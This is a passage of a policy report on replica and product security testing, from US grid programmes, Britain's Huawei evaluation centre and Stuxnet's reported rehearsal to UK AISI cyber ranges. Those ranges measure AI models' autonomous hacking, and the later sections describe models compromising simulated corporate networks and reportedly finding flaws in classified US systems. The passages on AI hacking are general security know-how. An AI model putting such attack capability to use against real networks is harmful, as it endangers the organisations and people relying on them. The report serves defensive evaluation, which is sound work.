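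In October 2022, Kleinheider said that researchers had reported many more flaws and that vendors were working on patches. The Energy Department does not appear to have published the total number of products tested or flaws disclosed, so the programme's success is hard to judge. The public knows about some products in which testers found serious flaws, but not how many others they examined or whether any of those withstood the tests.

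The Department of Energy's *Cybersecurity Testing for Resilient Industrial Control Systems* says that the department's teams alert both the manufacturer of a flawed component and the companies that use it, so that those companies can protect equipment already in service. The 2026 slides include advice for utilities on what to do while they wait for a patch. Kleinheider doesn't explain what the department looks for when it reviews a flaw before disclosure. She also doesn't say whether any flaw goes through the equities process, in which the government decides whether to disclose a flaw or keep it for its own operations.

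Few manufacturers have joined publicly. According to the Idaho laboratory's announcements, GE Gas Power became the fourth in May 2023 and Rockwell Automation the sixth in February 2024. Westinghouse had agreed earlier that month to let the laboratories test a control system for nuclear plants. In December 2025, the laboratory still counted six participants, including GE Vernova. Kleinheider said in 2022 that some partners had not been announced, so the real number may be higher.

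Voluntary participation also biases the results, since a manufacturer that expects embarrassing findings can decline to take part. Six manufacturers might cover a larger share of the equipment in AI than in the power grid, though, because a few companies supply most of the accelerators, network cards and management controllers.

CyTRICS still tests products, but the Department of Energy now describes the programme more broadly. The older fact sheet described its work as vulnerability testing, forensic analysis and listing components. By August 2025, the department was saying that the programme develops ways to trace and protect the supply chains behind energy equipment. The programme's current website also prominently features tools and data for managing supply chain risk. The change may reflect how slow testing is. A team can spend months on one product, while a database of components can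 cover many products at once, though in less depth.

### The transformer at Sandia

In all these tests, the laboratory knew that the manufacturer had sent the equipment for testing. In one reported case, the government instead diverted equipment on its way to a customer, apparently because officials suspected tampering.

In the summer of 2019, a 500,000-pound (about 227-tonne) transformer arrived at the port of Houston. Jiangsu Huapeng, a Chinese company, had built it for the Western Area Power Administration, a federal utility. It cost nearly $3 million, according to Vice's *The Mysterious Case of the Missing 250 Ton Chinese Power Transformer*. Haddad (2020), in *Chinese transformer siezed by US government under possible security concerns*, summarised a Wall Street Journal report that officials had sent the transformer to Sandia National Laboratories instead of its intended destination,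 the utility's Ault substation in Colorado. The Journal published its report in late May 2020, a few weeks after President Trump signed an order restricting foreign equipment in the power grid.

Many observers assumed that the two events were connected. But a transformer is mostly metal and oil, so it was not obvious what a spy could hide in one, a question Alrich (2020) raised in *Joe Weiss solves the mystery!*. The most likely hiding place is the electronics attached to it. But the manufacturer's North American representative told E&E News, for *Trump’s grid order blindsides electricity sector*, that these came from American and British companies, and an industry official said that most of the digital controls were American.

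The main public claim that Sandia found something comes from Latham Saddler, a former director of intelligence programmes at the National Security Council. In a July 2021 interview, he said "They found hardware that was put into that", which Mabee (2021), a campaigner for grid security, quoted in a complaint to the federal energy regulator. Secure the Grid, an advocacy group, gives a longer version of the quotation, in which Saddler adds that the hardware gave somebody in China some ability to act on the transformer. Saddler might well have known this through his former job, but he gave no technical details, and the Energy Department has not publicly confirmed his account.

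Control Global's *Installed Chinese-made transformers can impact the grid today* also claims that the department diverted this transformer because someone had found hidden hardware in an earlier one. This too is unconfirmed. Bardin (2021) wrote in a submission to the department that a large Chinese-made transformer was operating at the Ault substation. If officials had found a backdoor in equipment bound for that site, it seems strange that they would leave another Chinese transformer running there, though they may have inspected it or judged it safe.

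Sandia does not appear to have published anything about the examination, so the case can't show whether a laboratory would find deliberate tampering in equipment it took from a delivery. It does show how secrecy can leave other owners of similar equipment uninformed, since utilities with transformers from the same manufacturer had only an anonymous suspicion and one former official's remark to go on. An AI developer would be in a similar position if a laboratory found tampering in a rival's servers and the government classified the finding.

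### Tools and installations

No published account of these tests mentions a classified attack tool. For the SCADA test bed, the Idaho laboratory lists network scanners, password crackers and fuzzing (feeding a program malformed data until it fails). CyTRICS researchers take devices apart and analyse their code, as commercial specialists do. The tools the examiners used at Sandia are unknown.

Secret information can, however, influence which products CyTRICS tests. The department may move a product up the list if intelligence shows that a hostile group knows of an unpublished flaw in it or has tried to infiltrate its supply chain. An AI programme could start in the same modest way, with an intelligence agency telling a laboratory which network card or controller to examine. Researchers without access to the agency's tools would then try to find a flaw on their own. The choice of product would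 still reveal something, but much less than the tools themselves would.

The grid tests can't show how much classified tools would add, because ordinary methods already worked so well. A major AI developer should have fewer unpatched machines and unencrypted passwords than a utility had in 2005. If ordinary tools failed against a copy of its servers, that would be only weak evidence that a state's tools would fail too.

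The other limitation is that laboratory tests don't show how customers install and run the products. The Idaho laboratory found it difficult even to define a standard configuration, since every customer changes something. So after testing a product, its researchers usually spent two or three weeks at a utility that used it, which they called "ground truthing". There they found problems that no manufacturer could have shown them. Firewalls still had rules for computers that no longer existed, and networks didn't match their drawings. At some sites, the office computing staff and the control-system staff had different names for the same servers. *Mitigations for Security Vulnerabilities Found in Control System Networks*, another paper on the Idaho visits, also reports that sites applied security measures inconsistently.

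Even on these visits, the researchers attacked only the utility's own backup or test system, after reviewing the working system's diagrams and firewall rules. An AI developer may have a similar system, a staging cluster where engineers try out updates before releasing them. Such a cluster would contain many of the developer's real settings, including some of its mistakes, and an agency could borrow or copy it instead of building a replica from a parts list. But the staging cluster might differ from the working one.

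CyTRICS still depends on utilities to explain how they configure and protect their equipment. In the 2026 slides, the Department of Energy asks them for this information and for figures on how much security improves when they fix a flaw. The request for figures suggests that after eight years the programme doesn't yet have good ones.

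## Government programmes that evaluate commercial products

CyTRICS depends on volunteers and publishes little about its results. Britain's programme for testing equipment made by Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, published far more. From 2010, a laboratory in Oxfordshire examined the products that Huawei sold to British phone and broadband networks, and had access to their source code. A board with government, industry and Huawei members reported on the work every year. The reports show what a well-staffed laboratory can learn about a supplier's products, and how hard it is to prove that customers run the same products the laboratory tested.

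### Who ran the Huawei centre

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury in November 2010 under an agreement between Huawei and the British government. Huawei owned the centre and employed its staff. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, oversaw the technical work until its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) took over.

In June 2013 Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee criticised Huawei's staffing of the centre as a "self-policing arrangement" and recommended that GCHQ run the centre itself, The Register (2013) reported. The National Security Adviser then reviewed the centre and decided that the staff should stay with Huawei. The UK Government's published summary, *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013), explains that Huawei had confidentiality agreements with hundreds of suppliers, which would have complicated outsiders' access to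 their code. The government also worried that taxpayers might become liable if GCHQ placed itself between a company and its customers. Instead, it gave GCHQ the lead in senior appointments and created an Oversight Board with a GCHQ chair and a Huawei deputy.

An AI developer has similar agreements with the companies that supply its chips and firmware. It could work around them as Huawei did, by employing government-vetted testers, but an intelligence agency might not trust a company's employees with its attack tools. GCHQ directed the Huawei centre's research into tools and techniques, but the board's reports don't mention anyone using classified ones.

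Permanent employees needed Developed Vetting, a high-level clearance that is mandatory for members of the intelligence services. The process typically took six months. Three recruits failed it in 2017 and had to leave. The centre still had 39 people at the end of both 2019 and 2020, close to its target.

Huawei evidently paid for most of this. The centre worked within an annual budget agreed with the company, which also provided the posts, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018* (2018). The government paid for Ernst & Young to audit the centre's independence each year. The auditors did not assess the quality of the testing, and they never found a serious problem with the centre's independence. In 2020, however, a contractual matter that the Oversight Board did not explain restricted the NCSC's freedom to choose which products the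 centre tested.

### What the centre tested and found

The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board annual report 2020* (2020) defines the centre's two main kinds of work. Product evaluations covered one product in isolation, while solution evaluations covered a British operator's deployment of several Huawei products working together. For solution evaluations, the centre built representative copies of the operators' networks. After moving to a larger building in 2018, it could keep several copies running at once instead of dismantling one to make room for the next. Solution evaluations are therefore a long-running precedent for testing copies of a system, although nobody has published how closely the copies matched the real networks.

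The NCSC wanted the centre to evaluate every relevant product at least once every two years. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) explains that the centre met that target on average until the pandemic, when it could do its most sensitive work only in its building, which was half-empty.

| Year of testing | Product evaluations | Solution evaluations completed | The board's conclusion |
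|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 27 | 3 | Limited assurance |
| 2018 | 39 | 3 | Limited assurance, with no material progress |
| 2019 | 42 | 4 | Limited assurance, with small improvements |
| 2020 | 24 | 5 | Known problems mostly fixed or on schedule, but no overall improvement in quality |

The centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other problems to the operators in 2018 and significantly more in 2019. Many were basic mistakes, such as default passwords, weak cryptography, and memory errors in software that anyone on the public network could reach. The NCSC attributed the increase to the centre's growing skill and to a few very badly written components, and did not think Huawei's products had got worse. The number of flaws found depends as much on the testers as on the product, so an AI developer whose replica test finds 300 flaws isn't necessarily less secure than one whose test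 finds 30.

*Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019) describes a comparison of two versions of the software for a 4G base station. The older version contained 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in four versions, along with 304 partial copies. The newer one contained only 6 complete and 17 partial copies, but it still seemed to include code with 10 publicly known OpenSSL flaws, some dating back to 2006.

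The centre also checked whether programmers had followed Huawei's own rule against certain unsafe functions for copying data in memory. On a circuit board that handled traffic from untrusted sources, about 11% of the direct calls to one family of copying functions used an unsafe version. Some of the source code also redefined the names of safe functions so that they called unsafe ones, which meant a reviewer would see a safe function where the product ran an unsafe one. The board thought that some developers might be deliberately hiding bad practice. Someone attacking only the finished base station might have found a few of the resulting memory errors, but probably wouldn't have discovered the redefined names. This is a strong argument for giving testers at least some source code.

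The NCSC did not believe that the Chinese state had caused the defects. Guo Ping, then Huawei's chairman, went further and said the 2019 report confirmed that Huawei equipment had no backdoors (Huawei, 2019). The report doesn't support that, because failing to find a backdoor doesn't prove that none exists, and the testers couldn't yet show that the code they had read was the code running in British networks.

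### Why the centre struggled to show binary equivalence

A compiler turns the source code that programmers write into a binary, the form that a machine runs. The centre's staff read source code, but the operators installed binaries that Huawei had compiled in China. To check that those binaries came from the source code it had read, the centre had to compile the code itself in Banbury and compare the result with Huawei's official release. Binary equivalence here means that the two binaries were identical or differed only in ways the centre could explain.

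In 2011 the centre first tried to rebuild a whole product from its code, but failed because a team at Huawei's headquarters had been sending it only the parts needed for features that British operators had bought. Huawei promised the full code in December 2016 and delivered it during 2017. Every new package contained more code than the one it replaced.

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) had been reviewing incomplete code for about six years. The HCSEC Oversight Board already knew about the incomplete deliveries when it published *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017), which still concluded that the centre had provided assurance that the risks to national security "have been sufficiently mitigated". The board's two earlier reports had also found the risks mitigated, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Puts Huawei on the Naughty Step for Security Issues*. The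 board lowered its overall conclusion only in 2018, although its 2017 report had also described a deeper problem.

That problem was that Huawei couldn't reliably reproduce its own binaries. Its engineers studied four products from different product lines and found the same failure in all of them. When the centre investigated, it found several causes:

- The virtual machines that Huawei used to build its software still contained files from earlier builds, which could end up in the new product.
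- Some compilers were out of date and could produce different binaries from the same source code, or changed how they optimised the code according to settings on the machine.
- Two components with the same version number could contain significantly different code.
- Many of the build environments were so disorganised that the centre could not easily recreate them.

By mid-2018, after a great deal of work by both sides, the centre could repeatably build one of the four products, a piece of broadband equipment, and match its source code to the binary. But no British operator was running that version, and none could install it, because it depended on other software versions that the operators didn't have.

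The NCSC began to doubt whether it was worth continuing product by product, and wanted Huawei to redesign its build process instead. The work continued anyway, and by the end of 2019 the centre had verified eight builds. But Huawei was still treating equivalence as a special project for Britain that year, and the NCSC doubted that it would last. In 2020 Huawei again supplied eight builds that met the NCSC's standard, and it promised to do the same for all official releases of its network products sold in Britain from December.

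Without proof that the binaries matched the source code it had, the centre could report real flaws in that code, but it could not rule out different flaws, or deliberate changes, in the binaries. This was one of the main reasons the HCSEC Oversight Board offered only "limited assurance" from 2018. Another was that customers didn't all run the same software. In 2019 four operators were using five versions of Huawei's 5G base station, and the centre had to analyse a separate body of code for each operator. The board also pointed out that matching a binary to its source code does not show whether the code is secure.

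### Whether the testing improved Huawei's products

Huawei usually fixed the individual flaws that the centre reported, and in 2020 it fixed all of them to the NCSC's satisfaction. It was much slower to change the engineering practices that produced them. The British government first asked Huawei in 2010 to keep proper track of its code and build tools. In 2016 the centre reported many remaining failures, but Huawei rejected the findings. In 2018 the centre found the same failures across the company's product lines. Huawei then promised to spend $2 billion over five years on reforming its engineering, but more than a year later the NCSC still hadn't seen a credible plan.

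Some fixes created new problems. In 2019 the centre found critical flaws in broadband equipment code that could be reached from users' own connections. Huawei issued the patch on time, but the patch also added a command that could switch off the product's other protections. A laboratory that retested only the original attack would have passed this patch. An AI replica laboratory should therefore re-examine the whole component after a fix.

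Hardware took the longest to fix. Many of Huawei's circuit boards ran an old operating system that its supplier would soon stop supporting. Work in the networks began 18 months after the NCSC discovered the problem. Huawei and the operators had updated or replaced 17% of the affected boards by the end of 2019 and another 35% during 2020. A further 23% reached the end of their supported life that year, which left about a quarter still to fix.

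The HCSEC Oversight Board and Huawei's *Media Statement Regarding the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report* both argued that finding such problems showed the arrangement was working. They have a point, since operators learned which equipment was weak and could restrict access to it, and the NCSC knew enough about the products to order a specific fix, as it did once in 2019. The NCSC also knew of no case of anyone exploiting the flaws in Britain. Skadden's *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019), a law firm's summary, called the 2019 report the most detailed public criticism of Huawei's security by any national government. Such criticism gives a company that wants to keep selling network equipment a strong reason to respond. Still, after eight years of testing, the NCSC did not consider Huawei's software engineering competent.

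The centre's influence declined for reasons that had little to do with its findings. In May 2019 the United States put Huawei under trade restrictions, which also covered the centre because it was part of Huawei's British business. The restrictions delayed some of the centre's tools and equipment, and in November 2020 Huawei moved it into a separate company to free it from them. Huawei also began replacing American components. A laboratory can lose much of its knowledge of a product when the supplier has to redesign it, and the centre would have needed to do much more hardware analysis. In July 2020, after Washington tightened the rules, the NCSC advised operators to stop buying certain Huawei products because it did not expect to be able to provide enough assurance about them.

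### Evaluated configurations in the United States

The United States has evaluated commercial products since the 1980s, mainly to help government buyers choose. In 1983 the Defense Department published its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book. It ranked systems from D, the lowest class, to A1, which required a mathematically specified design. A centre at the NSA assessed commercial products against these criteria under the Trusted Product Evaluation Program. The fairly modest C2 class required a system to identify each user, let users control access to their files, and keep a log of security events.

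A rating applied only to the evaluated configuration, meaning the exact version and settings that the evaluators had examined. Microsoft's Windows NT 3.5 received a C2 rating in 1995, and histories of the rating usually describe the evaluated machine as having no network connection. That was reasonable under the Orange Book, which dealt mainly with single computers. But most organisations bought Windows NT to run on a network, so the rating did not cover their machines once they were connected.

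Evaluations also lagged behind new releases. By the time Windows NT 3.5 received its rating, Microsoft was selling version 3.51. Version 4.0 came out in 1996 and received a C2 rating, this time with networking, in December 1999, about two months before Windows 2000 went on sale. Customers also had to choose between installing security updates, which took their systems out of the evaluated configuration, and leaving known flaws unfixed.

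In the late 1990s the United States and its allies replaced their national schemes with the Common Criteria, an international standard that lets participating countries recognise one another's certificates. NIST and the NSA created the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP) to run the American scheme. Vendors pay private laboratories to do the evaluations, and NIAP checks the results. Each vendor writes a document specifying which functions and settings the laboratory will examine, so the vendor may be able to leave out those likely to cause problems.

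Critics complained that the higher assurance levels mostly required more documents about the product's design. NIAP later replaced these levels with standard requirements for each type of product, partly to make evaluations faster and easier to compare. The older programmes had still given vendors a commercial reason to add features such as access controls and security logs, because some government buyers insisted on a rating. Businesses would probably have demanded many of these features eventually.

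For a C2 rating or an ordinary Common Criteria certificate, evaluators mainly check that the required security functions exist and work, as the acceptance tests for accelerators in the SL5 draft do. Neither result means that a team with a state's resources tried to break the product.

### What a replica of an AI stack would inherit

A replica laboratory could avoid much of the work that binary equivalence required in Banbury, because it can attack binaries directly. It would only have to compare the cryptographic fingerprints of its software images with those of the images running in the developer's cluster, and nobody would have to rebuild the software.

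Some AI software compiles parts of itself for the particular chip when it starts, so two servers with identical images may run slightly different code. Testers who read source code to find flaws faster, or to look for deliberate backdoors, would again need to know whether the binary was built from that code. Requiring repeatable builds for a few critical programs, such as the one that loads the weights, would probably be enough.

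Multiple versions would be harder to avoid. A developer that uses several generations of chips, or rents servers from more than one cloud company, may run the same model on quite different stacks. The laboratory would then have to replicate each stack or accept that its results apply to only some of the machines. The weakest stack matters most because a thief needs to copy the weights from only one of them.

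Huawei had 30 days to supply source code to the Banbury centre and 12 weeks to supply hardware. In 2020 it was late on six of nine hardware requests, but the HCSEC Oversight Board was satisfied that this hadn't affected the centre's work. Slow deliveries would do more damage to tests of AI serving software. A copy may match the software for only a few weeks, so even the 30-day deadline would be too long.

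A government programme to test AI infrastructure would also need many staff who are in short supply. In 2019 the Huawei centre produced more than 50 evaluations and other reports with about 39 staff, or somewhat less than one staff-year per report. This is a crude average, because some staff were managers or built tools, but it suggests a laboratory of this size could not re-examine a whole AI stack every few weeks. The testers would need the same skills and clearances as people who carry out operations for the intelligence agencies, so the agencies would have to decide how many they could spare.

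The Windows NT rating illustrates a risk that better funding wouldn't remove. An agency might test a single server and find that its defences held, and the developer might then describe its whole cluster as government-tested. The developer would also have a motive to keep its weakest systems out of the test, as a vendor can under the Common Criteria. The NCSC insisted on choosing which Huawei products the centre examined, and an agency running replica tests should likewise insist on choosing which systems it tests.

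## Copies of whole systems used to rehearse attacks

The Energy Department's laboratories and the Huawei centre attacked products so that someone would fix them. States also appear to build copies of foreign systems to practise breaking them. The most famous example is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in 2009, reportedly after its creators rehearsed on copies of the plant's machines. If state attackers prepare this way, a replica test would attack a developer's stack much as they would when rehearsing.

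### Stuxnet and the centrifuges at Dimona

Iran enriched uranium at Natanz in centrifuges, which spin uranium gas very fast to concentrate the rare form that reactors and bombs need. Siemens controllers, a kind of industrial computer, ran the machinery. *Israel Tests on Worm Called Crucial in Iran Nuclear Delay* (Broad, Markoff and Sanger, 2011) describes two main parts of the worm. One sped up the centrifuges until their rotors wobbled and destroyed themselves. The other recorded the plant's normal readings and played them back, so that the operators saw nothing wrong and a safety system didn't shut the plant down.

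The public evidence for this much is fairly good. Ralph Langner, a German security specialist, ran the worm on his own racks of Siemens controllers. He found that it acted only when it detected a particular arrangement of controllers, running processes that seemed to exist only in a centrifuge plant. One section of the code appeared to send commands to 984 linked machines. International inspectors who visited Natanz in late 2009 found that Iran had taken exactly 984 centrifuges out of service. Iran's president later admitted that a cyberattack had caused "minor problems" with some of them.

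The evidence for the rehearsal is much weaker. Unnamed intelligence and military experts told Broad and colleagues that Israel had tested the worm on centrifuges virtually identical to Iran's at Dimona, its nuclear complex in the Negev desert. One of them, an American, said the worm worked because the Israelis had tried it out. Avner Cohen, who has written two books on Israel's nuclear policy, spoke on the record but said he had no specific knowledge of Israel's connection with Stuxnet. His sources had told him only that Israel had mastered this type of centrifuge. The American and Israeli governments would not discuss the matter, and Middlebury's *CNS Expert Cited by NY Times, Others on Israel-Iran Nuclear Rivalry*, a notice from Cohen's institute, called the operation "not officially confirmed".

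The United States got its own centrifuges after Libya gave up its nuclear programme in late 2003 and the machines went to Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. Iran used the same model, the P-1, because the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan had sold it to both countries. A participant in a CIA meeting in early 2004 recalled that experts there pushed for a secret plant to study the machines' weaknesses. Unnamed nuclear experts said the resulting plant "may" have played a role in testing Stuxnet.

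### What the copy could and couldn't provide

If the rehearsal took place, the attackers would have wanted it to learn how a spinning rotor would respond to the worm's commands. Langner's racks of controllers were enough to show which commands the worm sent, but finding out their effect on a rotor required running a centrifuge and trying to break it. Calculations alone would have been a poor guide because the P-1 is badly designed and unpredictable.

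Oak Ridge shipped some of its P-1s to Britain for a joint testing programme, which failed because nobody could get them to spin properly, according to unnamed experts. Cohen's sources said that Israel succeeded only with great difficulty. An agency that bought several racks of GPU servers might also struggle to get them working, since AI companies employ many engineers to keep their clusters running. A copy that kept crashing would be a poor substitute for the developer's cluster, so the agency would probably need to borrow some of those engineers.

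A working set of centrifuges alone would not have reproduced most of what was particular to Natanz. The attackers had to know which controllers Iran used, how it had arranged them and how many centrifuges it had linked together. Langner concluded that they knew the Iranian design intimately. American officials knew some of this. State Department cables from April 2009, published by WikiLeaks, describe urgent efforts to stop 111 boxes of Siemens controllers at the port of Dubai. According to one cable, Iran wanted them for its "uranium enrichment cascades", the groups in which centrifuges run.

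The worm also recorded the plant's normal readings once it was inside, so its makers didn't need to know them in advance. They still had to get the worm into the plant, and a copy of the centrifuges didn't help with that.

The attack stopped some of Iran's operations, but others survived. It's unclear whether differences between the copy and the plant were part of the reason.

Stuxnet's makers had to obtain their target's settings by spying, but an AI developer could give its settings to the agency testing it. This seems a reasonable shortcut, though the developer might object that it makes the test unfairly hard. A foreign service with OC5's budget can buy many of the same servers, and it has years to recruit or hack someone who knows the settings.

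### Idaho's work with Siemens

By early 2008 the Department of Homeland Security and Idaho National Laboratory were studying the Siemens Process Control System 7, which American intelligence agencies had identified as key equipment at Natanz. Siemens cooperated, and that July the company and the laboratory gave a joint presentation at a conference in Chicago. The 62-page presentation, which later disappeared from a Siemens website, included pictures of the controllers being tested in Idaho and described many ways an attacker could exploit holes in the system.

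Siemens and the laboratory both confirm that they worked together. Siemens called it routine security work. The laboratory told Broad and colleagues that it had many such partnerships and that the presentation did not detail specific flaws that attackers could exploit.

Nobody has shown that the work helped Stuxnet's makers. Broad and colleagues write only that it gave the laboratory "the chance" to find the flaws that the worm exploited a year later. The laboratory said it couldn't comment on its classified missions, leaving open whether it had passed its findings to intelligence agencies. The timing suggests a connection, but Siemens sold these controllers all over the world, and an agency could have bought some and found the flaws without the laboratory's help.

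Still, an AI developer's lawyers are likely to cite this case if they fear that an agency will keep the flaws it finds. Siemens could not clear up the suspicion afterwards, because only the government knew where the findings had gone.

### The National Cyber Range

The US Defense Department has a permanent facility for building copies of networks, called the National Cyber Range. A cyber range is a closed network that imitates a real one for testing or training. According to *National cyber range rapidly emulates complex networks* (2012), the facility hosted seven large experiments for several defence organisations during a trial year. The department's Test Resource Management Center took it over in October 2012.

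The Test Resource Management Center's *National Cyber Range* describes how a test works. The customer and the range's staff agree on a specification in a series of meetings. The staff then reserve part of the range's computers and install the operating systems, routers, firewalls and servers the specification lists. A copy can have up to 40,000 nodes, or connected machines, and can include an imitation of the public internet with its own web and email servers. During the test, sensors collect the data the customer requested.

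The data belong to the customer, and the center shares them only with the customer's approval. If an intelligence agency ordered a test of an AI developer's systems, the agency would own the record of the developer's weaknesses.

The range can handle information up to Top Secret / Sensitive Compartmented Information, which covers closely held intelligence. It can run four tests at once at different classification levels while keeping them apart. Any wireless equipment sits inside a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. The center says that these precautions allow "the unconstrained use of malware". Customers can also run tests remotely over a separate military network, though an agency worried about exposing a hacking tool would presumably work on site.

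Afterwards, the staff clean all the equipment, "leaving no trace" of the copy or its data. The center says they can then reuse machines at a different classification level, but it claims this only for equipment that the range provides. This suggests that an agency wouldn't have to destroy everything a classified tool had touched. However, most of the nodes are virtual machines, simulated computers that the staff can delete. A physical server is harder to clean if an attacker has altered its firmware, and the center doesn't explain how it would check for that.

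Virtual machines also can't reproduce the firmware of a particular management controller or the memory protection of a particular accelerator. Customers can get around this by connecting their own equipment as "black boxes", without putting the range through a new security accreditation. An agency could therefore connect one rack of the developer's real servers to a virtual copy of its management network and login systems. This would probably cost far less than a physical copy of a cluster, and testers would still have real hardware where firmware matters.

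The range has since grown. The Test Resource Management Center's *National Cyber Range Complex* describes several sites on a shared network and lists mission rehearsal among their uses. The complex is meant to improve both the resilience of American systems and "the effectiveness of our offensive capabilities". The department evidently already has a place to try out attacks on copies, and it would be a sensible place to run a replica test. I found no public sign that it has ever held a copy of an AI developer's cluster. The department also does not appear to have published any comparison of results on its copies with results on the real networks, which would be the best evidence of how useful the copies are.

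### The Last Ones

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI models, publishes much more about its ranges. It uses them to measure how well AI models can hack, not how well the networks resist attack. Its reports are still useful here because they explain in detail how the imitation networks differ from real ones.

AISI first tested models by questioning them in chat, and later with capture-the-flag challenges, in which an attacker exploits a weakness to retrieve a hidden "flag". According to *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025), these challenges were too simple and unrealistic for testing advanced systems and represented defensive monitoring poorly. AISI therefore started designing its own networks.

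One of these, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network. A full attack takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that Mythos Preview, made by the American company Anthropic, was the first model to complete the attack. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

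The following month, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview had finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower", a range that includes industrial control systems, in 3 of 10. The earlier version had never completed Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the office-computing part.

These networks are much easier targets than a well-run company's network. They have no active defenders and lack common defensive tools, and a model is not penalized for actions that would set off alarms. The attack also starts after someone has gained access to the network. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks, but could not say for sure whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

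The designers had also planted the vulnerabilities and arranged them in a chain, as AISI explained in July, so there was always a way through. A copy of a developer's cluster has no planted route, so if the attackers fail, the laboratory can't tell whether the defences were sound or the team wasn't good enough. One remedy would be to hide a few known flaws in the replica before the attack, since a team that missed those could easily have missed others.

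RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* agrees that evaluations need active defenders. RAND also observed one AI model saving time and money by building on another model's progress against the same target. A replica laboratory would have to restore its copy to a clean state between attempts, or the second team would get credit for the first team's work.

### Zero Energy

AISI's next major range addressed several of these weaknesses. It took five months to design, build and secure, and AI models solved it the first time AISI used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

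"Zero Energy" imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research, which makes it a better stand-in for an AI developer than The Last Ones. The American security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC helped review its security design. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes separate corporate, management and research networks, a dedicated workstation for administrators, protected internal traffic, and security software on each machine. AISI planted no route through these defences. The models started without login details and had to recover the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) of the research network's main administrator.

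Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

Two problems with the range made the models' task different from an attack on a real company. First, the builders had accidentally misconfigured a router, which let the models pose as machines inside the network and reach protected services without first breaking into the outer servers. A replica laboratory could easily make a similar mistake, so whenever attackers get in, someone should check that the developer's real system has the same flaw before reporting it.

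The second problem was that AISI had to switch off some Windows protections, including Credential Guard, which protects stored login secrets, because they didn't work well on the range's virtual machines, which ran inside other virtual machines. This may have made the models' task easier, since they were trying to recover a login secret. Any replica that replaces real hardware with virtual machines risks losing defences in this way, especially the chip-level protections that an SL5 data centre would rely on.

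The range also had no security team, human or AI, to respond to the attack, and its software lacked recent updates. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned that the results didn't prove AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he also said the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Zero Energy had no real users and none of the old, half-forgotten equipment that most companies accumulate. A copy can therefore be easier to attack than the original in some ways and harder in others, and it isn't obvious which matters more.

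At a few hundred dollars a run, the attacks are cheap enough that an agency could repeat them on its replica after every software update. This would help with both the shortage of cleared testers and the short life of a replica. The models also devised new techniques as they went, so an agency could learn a good deal without risking any secret tools. The main doubt is whether the models would do as well against firmware and accelerators as they did against a Windows network.

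### AISI's attack on its own staging platform

AISI has also had several AI models attack the staging version of its own platform. According to AISI, the defences and detection systems there "exactly mirror" those of the working version. All the models found problems worth patching.

AISI's test of its staging platform is probably the closest public example of a replica test at an organisation that works on AI. The copy was unusually faithful because AISI's engineers already maintained it. AISI also owned the system and ran the test itself, so it could presumably fix problems without waiting for permission to disclose them. However, the test did not involve classified tools. A staging platform also usually shares its underlying hardware design with many other systems, so the same exercise at an AI developer might reveal more about its software than about its chips.

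### The Mythos exercise on classified systems

At a Senate hearing on 11 June 2026, Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, reported an attack on much harder targets. He said that Mythos had needed only hours, rather than weeks, to break into "almost all of our classified systems". Warner was relaying what General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA and US Cyber Command, had told him, and he used it to argue that the government should require tests of advanced AI models before their release.

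On 23 June an unnamed US official gave the Associated Press a narrower account, carried in SecurityWeek's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says*. The official said that Mythos had identified some vulnerabilities in highly sensitive systems within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. Anthropic had worked with intelligence agencies on the tests through Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to the model. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment. Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos finds vulnerabilities in classified US govt systems* (2026) reports that the White House and the Defense Department did not immediately respond to questions.

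The difference between the two accounts matters because other defences may stop an attacker from reaching a flaw, whereas an attacker who breaks in has got past those defences too. Both accounts could be true, since Mythos could have found some flaws within hours and exploited them later, or exploited different ones quickly. Neither Warner nor the official said how many systems the agencies tested, what access Mythos started with, or whether anyone was defending the networks.

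It is also unclear whether the targets were copies. The Next Web's *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026) says the agencies ran Mythos against "their own classified environments", which sounds more like working networks but could also mean copies. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's powerful Mythos AI reportedly breached 'almost all' NSA classified systems* says the conditions were simulated, citing a statement by the writer of an Economist article that had quoted Warner.

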